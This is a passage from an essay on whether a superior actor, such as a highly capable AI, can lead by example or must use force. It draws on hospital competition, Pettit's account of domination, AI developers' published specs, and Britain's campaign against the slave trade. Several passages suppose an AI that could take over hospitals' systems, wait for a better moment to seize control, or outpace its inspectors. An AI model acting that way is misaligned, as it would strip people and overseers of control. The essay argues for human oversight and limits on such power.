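An AI's success can put pressure on people who have never dealt with it. Suppose ten hospitals perform an operation equally often, at a cost of $10,000 each time, and an insurer pays every hospital the average cost. The AI's method reduces the cost to $8,000. When the first hospital adopts it, the average falls to $9,800, so that hospital makes $1,800 on each operation and the other nine lose $200. Once nine have adopted it, the average is $8,200, and the last hospital loses $1,800 on each operation. That hospital must adopt the method or stop offering the operation, even though nobody has threatened it.

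Political scientists count this kind of competition among the causes of policy diffusion, and it can spread changes that nobody wanted. All ten hospitals might have preferred a slower system that gave nurses more time with patients, but none could stay competitive if it were the only one to keep that system.

Sharma and colleagues summarise a broader version of this argument, made by Kulveit and colleagues in 2025. As AI becomes more capable, it displaces people from their roles in the economy and culture, which leaves them less able to keep the economy and culture in line with human values. Sharma and colleagues add that this could begin while people still work alongside AI. Teams that leave their judgement to an AI might outcompete people who do not, even if the teams' work reflects human values less well. This is a prediction that a study of single conversations can't test.

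Competitive pressure is sometimes good. If the tenth hospital is losing patients because more of them die there, the pressure comes from the patients' choices, and protecting the hospital would keep people in worse care. The pressure also depends on rules that people can change. If the insurer reimbursed each hospital for its own costs, the tenth could hold out indefinitely, at the expense of everyone who pays premiums.

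The AI could reduce the pressure by offering its method to all ten hospitals at once. It could also publish the method in separate parts, so that a hospital could adopt the infection controls without the scheduling. But it can't remove the pressure entirely, because any method that saves money gives the hospitals that use it an advantage.

### Power that the AI never uses

Suppose the AI avoids all of these problems but could still take over every hospital's computers at any time. The philosopher Philip Pettit's work implies that this power matters even if the AI never uses it. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit distinguishes interference from domination. One person dominates another by having the power to interfere in their choices at will, without having to consider their interests. A slave with a kind master may go for years without a beating or even an order, but can do nothing without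 the master's permission. Pettit concludes that the slave is unfree the whole time. By the same reasoning, hospitals that a benevolent AI could take over are not free to ignore its example, because they can do so only with its permission.

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that how much freedom people lose depends on how likely others are to interfere, so a power its holder will almost certainly never use takes away very little. Pettit replies that people could then make themselves freer by flattering the powerful, since flattery makes interference less likely. He thinks flattery helps people cope with a lack of freedom but does not end it.

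Flattery would also be a problem for the AI. A hospital that knows what the AI could do might copy its method just to stay on good terms with it. Like the minister Ji Kangzi, the AI might be unable to tell admiration from fear. Even if Carter and Kramer are right about freedom, power that the AI never uses can therefore make its example less effective.

Pettit thinks some people can have more power than others without dominating them, as long as the others control how that power is used. He imagines someone who gives a friend the key to the drinks cupboard and tells the friend to return it only at a day's notice. The friend can refuse to hand over the key tonight, but only because the cupboard's owner set that rule and can end it.

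An AI would need more than a good record to convince people of its restraint, because an AI waiting for a better moment to take over would have the same record. Great powers have often become more willing to intervene as they grew stronger. Giving something up would not be enough either, since it could show that the AI believes in its method but not that the AI will never impose that method on people.

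The AI's restraint would be more believable if it could not easily take over, for instance if it had no access to the other hospitals' systems and outsiders could inspect it and shut it down. But a much more capable AI might find a way around these limits, and the inspectors might not understand what they saw. Whoever could shut the AI down would also have power over everyone who depended on it. If that was a single company, the hospitals would be under the company's power instead of the AI's, so on Pettit's view they would need some control over the company too.

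### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values, one of which is human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Anthropic published its current document, a constitution for Claude, in January 2026.

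Both companies rule out manipulation. Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to influence people by legitimate means, including evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. It treats any influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign. Blumenthal-Barby similarly asks what people would think of an influence if they knew about it. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI's ban on using its models for large-scale manipulation is among the "red line" principles that did not change in October.

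The two documents also give similar guidance on how a model should treat people's decisions. The Model Spec warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. The model should point out consequences a person has overlooked, but not treat its guess about what they would eventually choose as a choice they have made. Anthropic asks Claude to be cautious about promoting its own views, because it talks with so many people that it could have an outsized effect on what society thinks. Anthropic also asks Claude to avoid encouraging reliance that a person would not endorse on reflection.

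Both companies want their models to accept correction and shutdown. Under the Model Spec, models should also make their actions easy to follow and report any sign that oversight has failed. Claude may object openly and refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it may not lie, sabotage work or try to escape. For now, Anthropic ranks accepting oversight above Claude's other ethical values, because flawed training could have given Claude bad values without anyone noticing.

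The companies differ more on whether a model should have aims of its own. As Mowshowitz observes, OpenAI relies mainly on rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI said that its models should not autonomously pursue the company's goal of benefiting humanity. It argued that if they did, the company would be settling moral questions for everyone. A model that followed this policy would not set out to improve hospitals, even by example, unless someone asked it to. Anthropic wants Claude to care about the good of the world, which makes Claude more like the virtuous ruler whom Confucius admired. It also makes the limits on Claude's power more important, since Pettit does not consider good intentions enough.

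These documents set out what the companies want but do not guarantee how the models will behave. The companies can also rewrite the documents. In October, for example, OpenAI changed its principle on controlling an AI's side effects into one that users can override.

### Should people hand over decisions?

If an AI's example is good enough, people might choose to give it control. In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. They argue that if self-driving cars prove safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. By the same logic, they argue, once AI has proved better than people at preventing disasters,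 it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, for people to insist on staying in control.

In a February interview that Mills quoted, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He has also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek).

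On the day the Axios report appeared, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". In his view, the report confused AI governing society, which he opposes, with AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a drug. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

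Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with Amodei. Axios stood by its story. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) observes that Amodei had not addressed his previous remarks on the topic, although Castro notes that he pointed to earlier essays and interviews where he had called for democratic oversight.

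Amodei, Wang and Altman all reject handing society over to AI, so they disagree mostly about which work is a task and which is governing. The distinction is hard to draw. For example, scheduling surgeries at one hospital is a task, but an AI that schedules them at every hospital in a country also decides who waits longest, which is normally a political question.

Free consent might not settle the matter either. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that people may not sell themselves into slavery, because doing so would destroy the freedom that justifies letting them choose. Nozick thought a free society would allow it. Both were considering one person's choice about their own life, whereas a country that handed its government to an AI would also bind people who voted against it and children not yet born.

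Handing power to an AI is easier to defend if people can reverse it. An elected government could let an AI allocate hospital budgets for four years and then decide whether to continue. But that decision would offer little protection if by then no official could tell whether the AI had allocated the budgets well. Anthropic's constitution urges extreme caution about granting AI high-stakes power that people could not take back, and says the company wants to avoid such decisions for now wherever possible.

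## When is example not enough?

An example leaves the decision to whoever might copy it. That is a problem when the decision harms people who have no say in it. Example can also fail when people gain by letting others make the sacrifice, or when they want the outcome the actor hopes to prevent. Even when people are willing to follow, the danger may arrive before the remedy can spread.

The Atlantic slave trade involved harm to third parties, free-riding, and people who wanted it to continue. Britain abolished its own slave trade in 1807, but the Atlantic trade lasted another sixty years.

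### Britain gives up the slave trade

Britain had more to lose from ending the slave trade than any other country. Its ships carried 52% of the captives who crossed the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and its colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–06 (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999, *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*). Abolitionists expected other countries to follow quickly, and a few did. The United States banned slave imports in 1808, Sweden left the trade in 1814 and the Netherlands left in 1815. But the American government did almost nothing until 1862 to stop slave traders from using its flag, and Brazil and Cuba kept importing slaves.

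Slave traders shipped an average of 525,000 people per decade between 1811 and 1850. Kaufmann and Pape call this "almost unabated", though it is about a third below the 771,000 shipped in the 1790s. If Britain carried 52% of the earlier total, other countries carried about 370,000. On that rough estimate, their trade grew by about 40% after Britain left, which replaced nearly two fifths of Britain's former share. Some of the traders were British subjects sailing under foreign flags.

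In the 35 years after abolition, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly 25%, while production in competing slave economies rose by more than 210%. By 1850 Britain's share of the world's sugar had fallen to 15%. Foreign planters who studied these results could correctly conclude that giving up slave labour was bad for business. Learning from results helps good policies spread when followers share the leader's goals, but here it worked against abolition.

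Britain's sacrifice was large enough to be a believable signal, but slave traders learned nothing useful from it because they already knew how captives suffered and how much money the trade made. Many foreigners also doubted Britain's motives. French and American critics suspected that Britain searched ships for slaves as a cover for controlling the seas.

As long as Britain left Brazil free to ignore its example, Brazilian planters could choose for themselves, but their choice harmed African captives who had no part in it.

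### Treaties, payments and a navy

From 1814 Britain tried to get other countries to help enforce a ban on the slave trade. It wanted each side's warships to have the right to search the other's merchant ships, and courts with officials from both countries to try seized ships. The courts would also be able to condemn a ship that had clearly come to collect slaves, even if none were on board yet. Britain also offered money, including £400,000 to Spain in 1817. Most governments promised to end the trade but refused effective searches, which they considered an infringement of their sovereignty. Agreement with most countries achieved little, because a trader could switch to any flag that the British navy still had no right to search.

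Britain then used more force. It increased its patrols off West Africa from fewer than ten ships before 1835 to about thirty from 1844. In 1839 Parliament authorised searches of Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent, and in 1845 it did the same for Brazilian ships. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships there. That September Brazil passed a law against the slave trade and began to enforce it. Cuba, the last large importer of slaves, banned further imports in 1867.

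Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the total cost to Britain was 1.78% of national income a year for sixty years, and that about 5,000 Britons died, mainly of disease. The diplomacy, courts and navy cost only 0.05% of national income. The largest items were the lost slave-trading business (0.55%) and lower exports to the British West Indies (0.54%), and dearer sugar added another 0.24%. (The separate items add up to 1.95%, so some presumably overlap.) In money, setting the example cost Britain about 35 times as much as making others follow it.

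### What historians dispute

Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80% of the slave trade. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) gives less credit to the patrols, which used more than 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet at their peak. They captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but reduced the trade only modestly. The big fall came with Brazil's 1850 law against the trade. These accounts are partly compatible, since Brazil passed the law just after British warships attacked its ports. But some historians of Brazil give more weight to its domestic politics, including fear of slave revolts.

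Historians also argue about why Britain campaigned for abolition. In 1944 Eric Williams proposed that West Indian slavery was already declining and that abolition suited British capitalism. Kaufmann and Pape regard this as discredited, because sugar production was at a record high in 1805. In their account, the campaign's core supporters were Protestants outside the Church of England, who acted not purely out of concern for Africans but also because they saw slavery as one of several national sins for which God would punish England. Governments needed their goodwill, and later their votes. If this is right, Britain's willingness to pay depended on its religion and on close elections, and another country with the same power might not have acted.

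Others question the campaign as a model. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* criticises heroic accounts of it and recommends that liberals use force sparingly. *Unanticipated consequences of "humanitarian intervention"* (2010) accepts that the campaign largely succeeded but emphasises that it turned out to require far-reaching corrections.

### Dangers that spread faster than copying

The slave trade lasted long enough for other countries to copy Britain's abolition of it if they had wanted to. In an epidemic, even those willing to follow an example may not have time. Infections that double every three days multiply about a thousandfold in a month, while policies usually take years to spread. Medicaid took four years to reach nearly every American state, even though the federal government was sharing the cost.

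Frightened governments can copy one another quickly. Most rich countries closed their schools within a few weeks of one another in March 2020. But even a two-week delay lets infections that double every three days grow about 25-fold. Nobody could yet know how well the closures worked, and governments that copy a measure before seeing its results will spread a bad one as readily as a good one.

Example is also not enough when a single holdout can cause the harm. If 99 of 100 laboratories adopt a safer way to store a deadly virus, the last one can still release it. Similarly, slave traders could keep operating as long as there was one country whose ships the navy could not search, because they could fly its flag.

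### Leaders who can reward and punish

Free-riding is easier to study in a laboratory. In *Can Leading by Example Alone Improve Cooperation?*, Zhang, Elvis and colleagues (2024) had 160 Chinese students play a public goods game in teams of four for 32 rounds. Each student had 20 tokens per round, and contributions earned the usual return.

Ten teams had no leader. In the other thirty, a randomly chosen member gave first in each round, in view of the others. In ten of these teams, the leader could only set an example. In another ten, she could also spend her own tokens on rewards, and each token added three to a follower's earnings. In the last ten, each token she spent instead took three from a follower's earnings.

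| Type of team | Leader gave | Each follower gave | Leader earned | Each follower earned | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leader | – | 4.7 | – | 22.8 | 22.8 |
| Example only | 11.9 | 6.2 | 20.3 | 26.0 | 24.6 |
| Example and rewards | 15.1 | 12.1 | 21.0 | 32.9 | 29.9 |
| Example and punishment | 15.6 | 13.9 | 25.5 | 27.2 | 26.8 |

Example alone raised the average contribution from 4.7 to 7.6 tokens, but about three fifths of the increase came from the leader herself. Her followers did not give significantly more than people in teams without a leader. Followers gave about twice as much when she could reward or punish them. Punishment also protected her from exploitation, so she earned nearly as much as they did.

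Zhang and colleagues report that neither power significantly raised final earnings above those in teams with example only. But their published averages for the teams with powers give one leader the same weight as three followers combined. The table weights everyone equally, which makes the gain from rewards look much larger. Some of that gain came from the experimenters, though, who supplied two of every three tokens that a follower received as a reward. The design also made leading by example harder, because a new leader each round has little chance to build trust.

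The power to punish does not make a leader's conduct less important. *Group leaders establish cooperative norms that persist in subsequent interactions* compares groups in which only the leader can punish with groups in which everyone can. A leader who cooperated could get more cooperation from her group than peer punishment did, and people went on cooperating after she could no longer punish them. When the leader didn't cooperate, peer punishment usually worked better.

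Outside the laboratory, example and pressure often occur together, as they did when AI companies opened their safety work to outsiders in 2026. In September Anthropic promised independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, and Sam Altman responded by promising the same at OpenAI, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Later that month both companies signed a White House accord, pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators. In October Anthropic gave this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites both its own promise and the accord. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI credited the accord and did not mention Altman's promise. OpenAI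 may have been copying Anthropic, trying not to look less safe than a competitor, or preparing for what the government would want, and any of these motives could have led to much the same announcements in the same order. Both companies also had recent safety incidents to learn from, which Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses to argue for such access. Researchers told NPR, for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that OpenAI's programme falls far short of what it had promised, but that doesn't settle the question of motive, because a company might fall short either if it only wanted to satisfy the accord or if it was copying a rival half-heartedly.

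### Can outsiders force a country to become democratic?

Where example fails, force may fail too. In *Forced to Be Free?* (2013), Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten tested whether countries become democratic after another government removes their leader by force or threats. They examined seventy such cases from the twentieth century. Interveners don't choose countries at random, so Downes and Monten compared these countries with similar ones that had kept their leaders.

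On average, countries where foreign powers removed the leader became little more democratic than others and were no more likely to end up as stable democracies. The Belfer Center's *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, the researchers' own summary, adds that democracies were no better at bringing democracy than dictatorships were, and the United States was no better than other democracies. Replacing only the leader worked worst. For example, the men who took power after American-backed coups in Iran in 1953 and Chile in 1973 ruled as dictators.

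Interveners did better when they built institutions, for example by organising elections, but only in countries that were already economically developed, had few ethnic or social divisions, or had governed themselves democratically before. West Germany and Japan were industrial economies with little ethnic diversity. France, Belgium and the Netherlands also became democracies again in 1945, but the Allies were restoring governments that Germany had overthrown. Poor and weak states are the easiest to invade, but they are also the least likely to become democratic afterwards.

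Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, finds most of this persuasive but questions the study's choice of cases. It leaves out the Balkan peace settlements of the 1990s and countries such as El Salvador, where the United States pushed an allied government to liberalise without removing its leader. Some of the countries involved became more democratic. Peceny points out that efforts to build democratic institutions were associated with more democracy across the full data. The link was weaker among closely matched countries, where chance alone could produce one that strong up to one time in ten. He thinks a wider set of cases might strengthen the link, though it would also include more failures.

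Many interveners never wanted democracy. William Nomikos responds to this difficulty in Nomikos, Downes and Monten's *Correspondence* (2013), a published exchange about the study. He reclassified some of the cases as attempts to impose democracy and estimated their effect separately.

Another reply, in Boston Review, objects that studying only interventions ignores the harm done by leaving a murderous government in power. Downes and Monten's comparison with similar countries partly answers this, because it shows how democratic a country would probably have become without an invasion, but it doesn't show how many people the old ruler would have killed. However, Downes reports in Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn’t Work* that more than 40% of countries have a civil war within ten years of a foreign-imposed regime change, although this may be partly because interveners pick countries that are already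 unstable.

An imposed democracy is also unlikely to make its neighbours much more democratic by example, which is what George W. Bush hoped Iraq would do. *Democratic Domino Theory*, using data on more than 130 countries from 1850 to 2000, estimates that a country's level of democracy changes by about 11% of the average change among its neighbours. If one of a country's five neighbours gained ten points on a scale of democracy, the neighbours' average would rise by two points and the country's own score by about 0.2.

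Force worked better against the slave trade, probably because Britain mostly needed other people to stop doing something. A navy can seize a ship whatever its captain believes, but a democracy needs officials, voters and losing candidates who follow its rules. When Britain tried to do more than stop ships, it usually failed. In 1840 it sent an abolitionist, David Turnbull, to Havana as consul to press for the release of people traders had landed illegally. A slave revolt followed in 1844, after which the authorities persecuted free Black people and banned searches of plantations. An armed expedition to "civilize" the Niger valley in 1841–42 collapsed with heavy loss of life.

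### Example with a few enforced limits

This difference suggests a mixed arrangement. A superior actor would offer examples of how to live well, which people could copy or ignore, while somebody enforced a short list of limits on harming others. Nozick's competing communities under a minimal state are one version, and Mill's argument for using force to stop a foreign army from deciding a civil war is similar.

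Some limits may be enforceable just by refusing to deal with offenders, as in Ao and Wu's model of selfish players. Britain did something similar when it taxed foreign sugar, much of it grown by slaves, more heavily than its own. This cost British consumers more than £5 million a year. After Parliament ended the difference in 1846, sugar production in Brazil and Cuba grew rapidly, and traders were soon shipping more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa. The tax had probably been holding back the slave trade, though the trade had survived it for decades.

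People would still disagree about what counts as harm to others. A hospital that ignores the AI's safer method harms its patients, who may have no other hospital nearby. If every such harm justified force, the AI could impose its methods almost anywhere. A narrower rule would set a maximum rate of avoidable infections and let each hospital decide how to stay under it.

A short list can also grow. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes how the campaign against the slave trade produced a new idea of intervention, and abolition then became a guiding aim of "civilising" missions abroad. Britain annexed Lagos in 1861. Kaufmann and Pape think Britain's West African naval stations were nearly useless at the time except against slavery, but may have helped it move inland when European powers divided up Africa in the 1880s.

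If the superior actor were an AI, letting it set the limits would be a poor choice, because it would judge its own use of force and could lengthen the list whenever it thought best. Its developer would be little better, since one company would be making rules for everyone. Companies' present arrangements for outside checks have a similar weakness. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has over it.

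Governments have a better claim, but they may be the ones doing the harm. Britain's treaty courts included judges from both Britain and its treaty partner, so Britain could not condemn any ship it liked. But the courts had power only over countries that had agreed to them, and a rule that requires everyone's consent gives the worst offender a veto. Britain became more effective when it stopped waiting for consent, but then little restrained it except the strength of other navies.

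People could agree on the limits in advance and restrict the AI to detecting violations and presenting the evidence to a human court. In an emergency, the AI might act before going to the court, but it would have to stop after a fixed number of hours unless the court renewed its permission. This would work only if the court could understand the evidence and people could make the AI stop. The court would also need to hear from those the limits protect. Britain and Brazil negotiated over the slave trade for decades without anyone representing the captives.
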